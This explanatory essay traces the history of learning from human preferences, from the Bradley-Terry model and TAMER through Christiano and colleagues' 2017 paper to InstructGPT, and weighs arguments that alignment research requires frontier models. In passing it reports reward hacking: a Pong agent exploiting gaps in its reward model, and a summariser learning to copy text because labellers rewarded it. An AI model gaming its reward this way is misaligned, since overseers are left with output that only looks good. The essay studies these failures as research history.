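# Who gets credit for an alignment technique: the small-model paper that proposed it or the large-scale run that proved it?

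## What is the question, and why does it bear on frontier models?

An alignment technique is a method for getting an AI system to behave as the people who build or use it intend. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two outputs from a system and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks by giving each output a numerical score, and the system then trains to score highly. Preference learning is the broader idea of training a system from people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better.

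In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a version of RLHF that taught simulated robots to move and programs to play Atari games. In early 2022 OpenAI released InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions, and people preferred its answers to those of its predecessor, GPT-3. Many accounts of RLHF still begin with InstructGPT. OpenAI's own account also starts late. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* gives the shift from GPT-3 to InstructGPT and ChatGPT as "an early example" of the company's move towards more aligned models.

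The date matters beyond history because companies are building strategies on it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both argued that good safety research depends on working with the most capable models, which is also an argument for building them. If RLHF began in 2017, one of the most widely used alignment techniques came out of experiments that needed no such model, whereas if it began with InstructGPT, it came out of a company that owned one of the largest language models in the world.

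### Models, training and the frontier

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, one fragment at a time. Its parameters are the numbers that determine each prediction, and training adjusts them. GPT-3 has over 173 billion parameters, according to *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a strategy statement from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

Training begins with pretraining, by far the most expensive stage, in which the model works through an enormous body of text and each wrong prediction shifts its parameters a little. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no particular tendency to be helpful. If given a question, it may well produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Fine-tuning is further, much shorter training on chosen material that pushes the model towards a particular behaviour. RLHF as OpenAI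 used it for InstructGPT is a form of fine-tuning.

Size comes into the dispute because of how models change as they grow. In 2019 several of Anthropic's future founders worked out what the field calls scaling laws: make a model larger, train it on more data, and its performance improves by a predictable amount. Anthropic also holds that large models differ in kind from small ones, with sudden changes that nobody can predict. Both can be true, since average performance may climb smoothly while a particular ability turns up abruptly. A good deal then hangs on which pattern an alignment technique follows. If its benefit grows smoothly with size, researchers can measure it on small models and extrapolate. If the benefit first appears past some threshold, small experiments will miss it altogether. (Either sort counts as a scale-dependent technique.)

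A frontier model is one of the most capable models at the date under discussion. GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020 but is far behind the most capable models in 2026. So the claim "this research needs a frontier model" can be true one year and false a few years later, once models of similar ability are free to download.

### Four steps and three kinds of access

Asking when a technique "began" runs together four events that may lie years apart:

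- The first statement is the earliest publication that sets out the idea.
- The small-scale demonstration is the first experiment in which the technique works, on a model or task well below the frontier of its day.
- Validation at scale is the first experiment showing that it works on a model at or near the frontier of its day, on tasks people care about.
- Deployment is routine use in models that companies offer to the public.

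People usually describe the 2017 experiments as RLHF's small-scale demonstration and InstructGPT as its validation at scale. That is roughly right, though OpenAI tried the method on language models in between, which makes the division less clear. Other techniques need not go through all four steps in order. One publication can cover the first three, and a technique that has no effect on a small model has no second step.

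"Access to frontier models" is just as loose a phrase. It can mean any of three things:

- training a frontier model;
- being able to fine-tune one, or to inspect its parameters and internal workings;
- being able to query one, which means sending it text and reading what comes back.

These differ enormously in price. Training takes the resources of a large company, while querying often takes no more than a paid account. The middle kind requires the owner to release the parameters or let outsiders in. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies give "employee-like access" to a resident team of outside evaluators, who would check safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of both finished models and the training process. These evaluators would see a great deal of a frontier model without training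 one. Anthropic committed to the scheme at once.

How much outsiders will see in practice is less certain. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (December 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, credits the companies with letting evaluators in but finds that they get much less access than employees, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Outsiders can therefore get the middle kind of access, but on the companies' terms.

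### The case for working on large models

Anthropic published the fullest version of the argument on 8 March 2023, writing that a major reason the company exists is its belief that safety research has to take place on frontier systems. It concedes that an experimental approach does not by itself require frontier models, since small models could conceivably teach researchers everything they need, but it gives four reasons for thinking that they do not.

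Anthropic argues that many of the most serious problems may arise only in systems near human level, and that progress on them is hard or impossible without such systems to examine. It also says that many safety methods "can only work on large models", such as Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles, and debate, in which two models argue opposite sides before a judge. Anthropic adds that it is most concerned about future models, so it needs to know how methods and properties change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody will have to produce compelling evidence of it, and the company expects that to require large models.

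Anthropic's reason about methods is the one that bears on credit. The company writes that it is impossible to "explore and prove out" these methods with small models, but exploring a method and proving it out are different activities. Researchers at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018, before language models could argue a case competently, so at least the first statement of the method did not depend on scale. Anthropic's claim is much more plausible when applied to proving that debate helps a judge reach the truth on hard questions. Elsewhere in the same document, the company allows for techniques that "will only become useful as AI systems become more capable", which describes ideas that people have before frontier models are capable enough to use them.

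The four reasons also don't obviously require training a frontier model. Observing a dangerous behaviour may take only queries, or inspection if the behaviour is well hidden. Trying out Constitutional AI takes fine-tuning. Studying how a method changes with scale takes models of a range of sizes, which somebody has to train, though not necessarily the people doing the study. Anthropic also says, almost in passing, that an organisation needs the institutional knowledge to put new safety research into real systems quickly, and this does favour the builder. A company that trains its own models has the further practical advantage of never needing anyone's permission to study them.

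Anthropic acknowledges that the policy involves a trade-off between speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology and leaving the most safety-conscious researchers stuck with systems far behind the frontier. People have long disagreed about whether RLHF, which made models more profitable, was "really" safety research. Anthropic believes it was, arguing in part that its own later work, including Constitutional AI, would have been impossible without it.

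OpenAI had made the point more briefly twelve days earlier. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published on 24 February 2023, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "Our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models." He argued more broadly that safety and capabilities are correlated in many ways and that treating them separately is a "false dichotomy", but that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should rise.

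Altman makes a weaker claim than Anthropic. He says where good work came from but leaves open whether it could have come from anywhere else. A company whose researchers spend most of their time on its most capable models will tend to find its best results there, whatever smaller models might have produced. His claim also depends on how we assign credit. To check it, we would have to list OpenAI's best safety work and match each item to a model. RLHF would surely be on the list, and we would have to decide whether to match it to GPT-3 or to the small networks of 2017.

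### What the companies say now

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and that it looks for safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable. It calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

OpenAI now makes another part of the argument more strongly. In 2023 it already planned to use AI to help people evaluate the outputs of more complex models and, in the longer term, to come up with ideas for better alignment techniques. By June 2026 it was presenting such help as necessary. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that they believe that to make sufficient progress on alignment "we will need AIs to iterate alongside us". On this view, researchers study capable models and also use them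 to test ideas and look for mistakes. Safety research then depends on capability in a different way, but for many purposes researchers would only need to query the models, provided that the companies sell access to their best ones.

Anthropic's closest formal restatement of the argument is in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, in the version that took effect on 8 July. Anthropic writes that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others pressed on, responsible developers "would lose their ability to do safety research". The argument goes back to version 3.0, which came out on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the company justified that version mainly as a response to a collective action problem.

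The policy's introduction states this loss without demonstrating it. A developer that paused could keep studying its existing models. At first it would lose only research on models more capable than its own, though it might eventually lose revenue and staff to the leader. The claim therefore depends on the premise from 2023 that research behind the frontier is worth much less.

Amodei's September essay complicates that premise. He argues that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the day could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to much effect, and because studying their alignment risks was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models, by contrast, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a very strong form of the argument for large models, since it rules out even the frontier of 2023 for some purposes. It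 is a little at odds with Anthropic's statement of that year, which gave research on those models as a major reason for founding the company. RLHF and Constitutional AI, which Anthropic counts among its achievements, also both date from 2023 or earlier.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic's theory of change "remains the same". One reason he gave for wanting to lead is that a company in front has more power to pull its rivals towards responsible practices, which is unrelated to what researchers can learn from a model. Mowshowitz answers that a company can exert this pull from second place, as Amodei concedes in a footnote, and that Anthropic's standards are still far too low.

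### The case against

Critics of the companies mostly object to the timing, and do not usually claim that a small model is as informative as a large one. They argue that plenty of work remains on existing models, since researchers cannot yet explain most of what happens inside systems much weaker than the best, and users keep finding ways around safety training. In their view, work that requires a more capable model can wait until one arrives, because much of the apparent value of doing it early comes from getting the easy results first, and those would be just as easy to get later.

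They also argue that building a more capable model to study catastrophes, unlike building a better telescope, brings the danger closer, because weak models cannot cause a catastrophe and strong ones might. In their view, the question is how safe a system is at a given level of capability, and reaching that level sooner does not make it safer. Some critics add that the companies making the opposite argument make their money by selling the models.

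RLHF divides this camp. Some fault the technique because InstructGPT hastened ChatGPT, which brought a great deal of investment into the field. Others defend RLHF as worthwhile safety research, arguing that refusing every technique with commercial value would rule out most of the realistic ones, but they still object to scaling up models for the sake of safety research. Amodei's position is now closer to that of this second group, since he wants to slow the growth of capabilities and spend the time on alignment. However, he would start the slowdown in 2026, years later than they would have.

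### One history, two counts

Both sides can cite RLHF as evidence. A critic who credits the first paper can point out that the method was published in 2017 and already worked on networks that a university group could have trained. Researchers applied it to language models later. By that standard, inventing the technique required no frontier access.

Someone who gives credit for proving a technique useful reads the same dates differently. RLHF was a promising result about video games until OpenAI tried it on large language models. In 2017 nobody knew whether it would help a system that writes English for the public, and testing that required a system that already wrote English reasonably well.

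The two accounts agree on the facts but differ over whether the achievement was having the idea or finding out that it worked. Finding out may well depend more on frontier access than having the idea does. The kind of access also matters. Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT required the ability to fine-tune GPT-3, not a new frontier model, although in early 2022 almost nobody outside OpenAI had access to GPT-3's parameters.

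## Where did learning from human preferences come from before InstructGPT?

The oldest part of RLHF is a formula from statistics. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method for turning paired comparisons into scores. If judges compare a set of items two at a time, the method finds a score for each item such that the gap between two scores predicts how often judges will prefer one item to the other. For items A and B with scores a and b:

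P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

Here exp(a) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power a. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess also predict results from the difference between two players' points. Ernst Zermelo worked out the same model for chess tournaments in 1929, but it is usually named after later researchers.

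Bradley and Terry's method only ranks things. The training method comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy to get more reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions. A programmer usually writes the function that calculates the reward by hand, which is easy for a video game that displays a score but very hard for a robot that has to scramble an egg.

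### Learning to predict the trainer

One way around the problem is to have a person give the reward. Researchers were doing this by 2001, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023). But an agent may need thousands of hours of practice, and a person would have to watch all of it.

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, at the University of Texas at Austin, had the agent learn to predict its trainer. In their system, which Knox and Stone (2008), in *TAMER*, first tested on Tetris, a person watched the agent play and gave it positive or negative signals. The agent built a model of those signals and chose whichever action the model scored highest. By its third game it was clearing more than 50 lines on average, and Knox and Stone reported that it learned about ten times faster than the best agents without a human trainer. (This is a claim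 about speed of learning and implies nothing about which agent ends up the better player.)

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, then presented TAMER as a general framework that anyone who knows the task should be able to use, even if they can't program. The experiments were small. The instructions for the Tetris trainers, some of whom came from outside computer science, allowed about ten minutes for practice and fifteen for the actual training.

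TAMER already had what people now call a reward model. Unlike in RLHF, the trainer rated single actions instead of comparing longer stretches of behaviour, and the agent took the action with the best predicted rating at each moment, without planning for later reward. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which each rating is negative, neutral or positive.

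### From ratings to comparisons

In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues treat TAMER as a forerunner and date the modern form of RLHF from 2011, when two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag formed one group, and Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz, Eyke Hüllermeier and Sang-Hyeun Park formed the other. Both replaced numerical rewards with qualitative judgements, such as which of two behaviours is better, and had the agent infer the objective from them. Hüllermeier also co-wrote the survey, so its account of who came first is not entirely impartial. But Christiano and colleagues, who had the most to gain from a later starting date, also name Akrour's group as predecessors in their 2017 paper.

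Akrour's group next tried to reduce the number of judgements a person has to make. *APRIL* (2012) added active learning, in which the system chooses each comparison to be as informative as possible. The group continued this work in *Programming by Feedback* (2014).

Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli of Oregon State University published *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. In their method, the agent showed an expert two short runs that began from the same situation, and the expert picked the better one. The system inferred the policy the expert had in mind from a series of these choices. They tested the method on four benchmark problems.

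By 2012, researchers had published most of the ingredients: short clips, pairwise choices, an inferred objective and a policy trained to satisfy it. But the systems were tiny. Akrour's group worked on small discrete problems and on continuous ones with four degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). They also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-picked features, so the system had to learn only the weights. The expert in Wilson's experiments was a simulation that drew its answers from the same statistical model the method assumed. This was a convenient way to test the algorithm, but it gave only weak evidence that the method would work with people, because people get bored and contradict themselves.

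### The 2017 method

The paper that people usually cite as the origin is by Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, was one of its six authors. The method is a loop:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and the system cuts clips of one to two seconds from the recording.
2. A person watches two clips side by side and picks the better one, or answers that they are equally good or that it is impossible to tell.
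3. The reward model, a neural network that gives each moment of behaviour a score, adjusts its parameters to predict the person's picks.
4. The policy trains by ordinary reinforcement learning, with the reward model's scores as its reward. The agent's behaviour changes, which provides new clips, and the process starts again.

In practice the steps run at the same time, so the agent goes on practising while the person answers.

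The third step uses Bradley and Terry's formula, except that a clip's score is the sum of the rewards the model predicts for each moment in it. Suppose those sums are 3 for clip A and 2 for clip B. The difference is 1, so the model predicts a 73% chance that the person will pick A. Training then penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer. The penalty is about 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. Over hundreds of comparisons, the model lowers its total penalty by giving higher scores to the kinds of clip people tend to prefer. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards pairs that the person could not compare.

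People also make mistakes. As the gap grows, the plain formula predicts agreement with near certainty, so a single mistaken answer penalizes the model heavily. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. In the example, the prediction becomes 0.9 × 73% + 0.1 × 50%, or about 71%. The prediction never goes above 95%, however large the gap.

They also trained several reward models, typically three, and averaged their outputs. The system showed the person the pairs on which the models disagreed most, in the hope of learning more from each answer. The researchers called this a crude approximation and found that on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

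### What the experiments found

The first tests covered eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forwards. The agent never saw the true reward function and learned only from human comparisons. With 700 comparisons, it nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. On a task with a four-legged robot, human comparisons worked better than comparisons generated from the true reward, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips where the robot stood upright.

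The results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score, probably because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, while the score rewards only actually overtaking it. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that short clips of that game are confusing to watch. On most of the games, training on human comparisons worked about as well as training on the same number of simulated ones, or slightly worse.

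Christiano and colleagues also taught agents three behaviours for which no reward function existed. The best known is a backflip by the one-legged robot. Almost anybody can recognise a good backflip, but it seems hard to write a formula for one. The robot learned it from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

These agents needed feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. In the introduction, the authors put the human time at between fifteen minutes and five hours, but in the experiments section they give thirty minutes as the minimum. The evidence has some weaknesses. Each result with real human feedback comes from a single training run, one of the authors supplied the comparisons for two of the robotics tasks, and the authors gave all the feedback for the new behaviours. But the results convincingly supported the paper's central claim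 that a practical amount of feedback is enough.

Another experiment, which used simulated answers instead of people's, became important later. When all the feedback came at the start of training, the agent learned to exploit gaps in the reward model. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it played endless identical rallies. The paper concluded that feedback has to continue as the policy changes.

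The experiments were small and cheap. The reward model for the robotics tasks had two layers of 64 units, with only 4,096 connections between them, a tiny fraction of GPT-3's parameter count. Training an Atari agent took about a day on a rented machine with one graphics card and cost about $25. The human labour cost more, about $36 for five hours at the US minimum wage.

### What its authors claimed

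Christiano and colleagues were careful about credit. They wrote that the basic approach, learning a reward function from human feedback and then optimising it, "has been considered previously". They said that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as Akrour's group and that their way of asking for feedback closely follows Wilson's. Of TAMER they noted that it also learns a reward function, but in much simpler settings, where an agent can learn the desired policy quickly. Their own key contribution, in their words, was "to scale human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning" and to learn much more complex behaviours. (Deep reinforcement learning is reinforcement learning with neural networks of many layers.)

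They also described how their work differed in scale from Akrour's. Their robots had dozens of degrees of freedom, while Akrour's problems had four, and in Atari games their reward model learned from the raw screen without hand-picked features. They collected about a hundred times more comparisons than Akrour's group but used less than ten times more human time, because judging a clip of a second or two is much quicker than judging a whole run.

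In their conclusion, Christiano and colleagues acknowledged a large literature and claimed to be the first to show that such methods could work, at an affordable cost, on what were then the most advanced reinforcement learning systems. A survey by Zhang and colleagues describes the paper in much the same way, as an extension of earlier preference-based methods to deep reinforcement learning. Stone, who co-invented TAMER, is an author of the survey, but on this point it only repeats the 2017 paper's own claim.

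The change of name has probably made the older work harder to find. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the 2017 paper used the 2011 term, preference-based reinforcement learning, and that "RLHF" came into use only in 2021 and 2022, at first for the same concept. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives "reinforcement learning from human preferences" as another early name. Someone who looks up the history of RLHF under its current name will therefore tend to find the 2017 paper, which later RLHF work cites, and may well miss the 2011 papers.

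### The first uses on text

Language was an obvious next step, since nobody can write down a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply. OpenAI's first attempt, in mid-2017, did not look promising enough to scale up. Researchers elsewhere were already training text systems on human judgements. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) lists earlier work, including that of Kreutzer and colleagues on translation and Jaques and colleagues on dialogue.

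In September 2019 two groups published summarisers that had learned from human judgements. The smaller project came from the Technical University of Darmstadt and Bar-Ilan University. At the time, researchers usually trained summarisers to score well on ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) first showed that ROUGE correlates only weakly with human ratings of individual summaries, at below 0.3 for most versions of the measure. More than half of the summaries with good ROUGE scores were not good according to human raters.

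They then trained a reward model on human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, which another group had collected. They tried training it to predict either a summary's rating or which of two summaries had the higher rating. The second method used the formula that Christiano and colleagues had taken from Bradley and Terry, and it generally worked better. Summarisers trained on this learned reward earned higher human ratings than the best existing systems.

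Their reward model processed text with BERT-Large, a language model that Google had released in 2018. They left BERT's parameters unchanged and trained only a small network on top, partly because they had so little data and partly because fine-tuning BERT on long articles would have required too much computing power. So a university group could come up with the idea and show that it worked, but could not fine-tune even a publicly available model.

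### GPT-2

The other group, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, used a version of the language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. It was about half the size of the largest GPT-2, which was close to the frontier for language models but not at it. They described the work by Böhm and colleagues as concurrent and wrote that it had studied one dataset in more detail, while they wanted to explore learning from human feedback more generally and "at larger computational scale".

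*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* presented the combination of preference learning and pretraining as new. The policy and the reward model both started from the same pretrained network, so the reward model began with some knowledge of language. People chose the best of four outputs instead of the better of two, so the preference formula had four terms in the denominator.

Text needed one more ingredient. If a language model trains only to please a reward model, it can drift into gibberish that happens to score well. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

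R = r − β × log(π / ρ)

In this formula, r is the reward model's score for a piece of text, π is the probability the model in training gives that text, ρ is the probability the original model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the value they used for news summaries, a text that has become ten times as likely as it was originally loses about 0.23 points. They took the idea for this penalty, now a standard part of RLHF, from Jaques and colleagues, who had been generating music and dialogue, and not from the 2011 papers or the 2017 one.

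The method worked very well on simple style tasks. After only 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the tuned model's story continuations to the original model's 88% of the time when the goal was a happy tone, and 86% of the time when it was vivid description. Collecting the feedback at the start was enough here, unlike in Pong.

Summarisation went less well, despite high scores. With 60,000 comparisons, the hired labellers preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% of the time on news articles. But the researchers found that the model was mostly copying, and on news, 98% of its sentences came straight from the article. Labellers also slightly preferred a simple program that copies the first three sentences. They had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, and a copied sentence is nearly always accurate and quick to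 check. The researchers acknowledged a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what the labellers had rewarded.

This validates the algorithm in a strange way, since it learned what the labellers liked and produced it. The arrangement for finding out what people want failed, even though preference learning exists to do exactly that. The early benchmarks could hardly have exposed this problem, because everyone agrees on what it means for a robot to move to the right.

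### Summaries, a second time

A year later, many of the same people published *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020). They wrote that their work followed both Böhm's and Ziegler's and was most similar to Ziegler's. The changes they listed were much larger models, feedback collected in large batches instead of a continuous stream, closer agreement between labellers and researchers, and some adjustments to the algorithm. They traced the reward model to older research on ranking search results, some of which had learned from users' clicks.

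The team put most of its new effort into the labellers, giving them detailed instructions, answering their questions in a shared chat room and sending them regular feedback. As a result, labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, while researchers agreed with each other on 73%. In the earlier project, researchers had agreed with labellers on only 46% of Reddit summaries, and with each other on about 60%. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier ones come from choices among four options, where guessing gets 25%, but the gap between researchers and labellers disappeared.

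Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the smaller model's summary to the one written by the post's author 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that was trained only to imitate human summaries. The larger feedback model did better still. They took this as a sign that learning from feedback also benefits from scale, though two model sizes are weak evidence of a trend.

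Part of the improvement came from length, since the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which cover more. After correcting for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time. The model also summarised news articles nearly as well as people did, without any training on news.

By September 2020, preference learning had worked on a language task that people care about, but not yet with a frontier-scale model. The full GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced a few months earlier, was about 26 times larger than the biggest model in these experiments.

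### Original compared with what?

The 2017 paper is usually called RLHF's "small-scale demonstration", and it does look small next to GPT-3, but compared with the work of 2012 it looks like a validation at scale. It took a known approach, moved it from toy problems to the benchmarks that reinforcement learning researchers cared about at the time, and replaced Wilson's simulated expert with real people. The paper called the systems state of the art, which was fair as a description of the algorithms, though a $25 training run was far from the most expensive work in the field. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had used vastly more computing power the year before.

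The 2017 paper's invention was a reward that a neural network learns from raw data. Such a reward could be used for language, whereas one built from hand-picked features could not, because nobody knows which features to pick. This is probably the best reason for starting the history in 2017. But the later papers contain inventions of the same sort. Ziegler and colleagues brought in the pretrained reward model and adopted the penalty for drifting, and Stiennon and colleagues worked out how to get reliable judgements from hired labellers. Methods rarely work in a harder setting without changes, so the people who validate them usually end up inventing something too.

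Another argument for dating RLHF to 2017 is based on the researchers' purpose. Christiano and colleagues presented their work as a step towards addressing concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from ours, while Knox and Stone mainly wanted agents to learn with fewer trials. If an alignment technique must have been proposed for the sake of alignment, the 2017 paper has a much stronger claim to be the first statement of RLHF. That definition is reasonable, but it makes the date depend on the researchers' motives, which don't change the algorithm.

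"Original" and "validating" therefore describe how a paper relates to the ones before and after it. The 2017 paper validated the work of Akrour's group and was the original for Ziegler's work on summaries, which Stiennon and colleagues then got to work properly. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers. Someone who credits the 2017 paper because they favour the inventor over the validator has applied that principle to InstructGPT but not to the 2017 paper itself. Applied consistently, the principle leads back at least to 2011, and it's not obvious where to stop. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) includes a French logic textbook from 1662 in its history.

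## What did InstructGPT show that earlier work had not?

Several of the people who had trained summarisers with RLHF went on to apply it to GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) presented the result, InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They did not claim to have invented the technique. They called their work "a direct application of RLHF" and said that their method followed the 2019 and 2020 papers on style and summaries. Christiano and Leike, from the 2017 paper, were also on the team, so its members shared the credit for the earlier work. The team claimed to have "validated alignment techniques from research in the real world". Earlier alignment research, in their account, had been theoretical or had kept to small artificial problems and public datasets.

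### How OpenAI trained it

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, after a screening test of how well they recognised sensitive text and how closely their rankings matched the researchers' own. Training then had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text a user sends to a model), and GPT-3 trained to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. The reward model learned from every pair in a ranking, so four answers gave 6 comparisons and nine gave 36.
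3. The model from the first stage answered about 31,000 prompts, with no human labels, and trained by reinforcement learning to score highly on the reward model. As in the earlier work, the score included a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

OpenAI did this with models of 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, the largest being the full GPT-3. It used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters for all three. Reward models with 175 billion parameters were less stable in training and took far more compute to use, and in early tests the smaller one led to equally strong results.

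Good prompts were scarce at first because customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, which was bad at following them. Contractors therefore wrote the first prompts, basing some on what people had said when they applied to use OpenAI's service. OpenAI trained an early version of InstructGPT on demonstrations alone and offered it to customers as a beta in early 2021. Customers typed instructions into it on a test page, under a notice that OpenAI might train on them, and OpenAI trained InstructGPT mostly on those instructions. Customers wrote only 11% of the training prompts in the first stage, but 80% in the second and all of them in the third.

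### What people preferred

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They preferred InstructGPT's 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt opened with a few worked examples of instructions and answers (few-shot prompting), which improves GPT-3's answers. The test prompts came from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training.

The smallest InstructGPT also beat GPT-3, with or without the worked examples, although GPT-3 has over a hundred times as many parameters. One of the paper's examples helps explain this. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with three more story assignments, while the large InstructGPT began the story. GPT-3 could very probably have written something similar, but it continued the text instead of following the request. The small InstructGPT is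 much weaker than GPT-3 by other measures, scoring 45 on a reading comprehension test where GPT-3 scores 64, but it attempts the task it is given.

Other improvements were patchy. On tasks where the answer should use only the text supplied, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but no fewer when it didn't, and they were no less biased on two standard tests. Because they followed instructions better, they also produced much more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be offensive.

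Most of this rests on the judgement of contractors whom OpenAI had trained and instructed. To check whether the preference for InstructGPT was limited to contractors who had supplied its training data, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had supplied none. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. The results also held on prompts that customers had written for plain GPT-3. But the judges had not written the prompts and had to guess what the customers wanted, a weakness the researchers could not remove.

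### Same size, different data

OpenAI also compared InstructGPT with models taught to follow instructions in another way. It fine-tuned the full GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks with an instruction attached to each task. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

These models are all the same size, so size can't explain the gap. Preference learning explains part of it, since InstructGPT won 73% of its comparisons with the model trained only by supervised fine-tuning. But the FLAN and T0 models won less than a third of their comparisons with that same supervised model, even though it had learned from only about 13,000 demonstrations.

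Ouyang and colleagues think the public datasets contain the wrong tasks. Researchers build them around tasks a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, which made up about 18% of what customers used the models for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Summarisation, the focus of most of OpenAI's earlier work on RLHF and language, made up about 4%.

InstructGPT had an advantage in this comparison because the test prompts came from the same source as its training data. That makes the comparison weaker evidence about FLAN and T0 as general methods. It doesn't affect the narrower finding that public datasets were a poor guide to what paying users asked for, which nobody could have learned from the datasets themselves.

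### The cost on benchmarks

RLHF made GPT-3 worse at some tasks. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the ability a model loses from training it to behave well. This loss matters for safety because developers may skip a technique that makes their product less capable. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, tested without worked examples in the prompt. Higher scores are better.

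| Benchmark | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Reading with reasoning over numbers (DROP) | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The last column shows the effect of the paper's main change to the algorithm, which paired each reinforcement learning step with an ordinary pretraining step on text from GPT-3's original training data to preserve the model's existing abilities. This reduced the performance losses, and labellers liked the answers almost as much. On DROP, it recovered little of the loss in the test above, but most of it when the prompt included worked examples.

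Ouyang and colleagues tuned the strength of this correction on their smallest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters. They found that weights of 20 or more restored its scores, and settled on 27.8, which worked well at all three model sizes. They also tested a simpler fix on the small model, strengthening the penalty for drift, but even a hundred times the usual penalty did not solve the problem. So the paper usually treated as validation at scale also contains a small-scale demonstration, and its result carried over to a model more than a hundred times larger.

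### Anthropic's experiments with size

Anthropic was running similar experiments at the same time, on seven models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest was about a third the size of GPT-3. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) justified working on language models by arguing that anyone who can address a problem directly "needs a good excuse for not doing so", and that the excuse had been the lack of capable general-purpose models to study.

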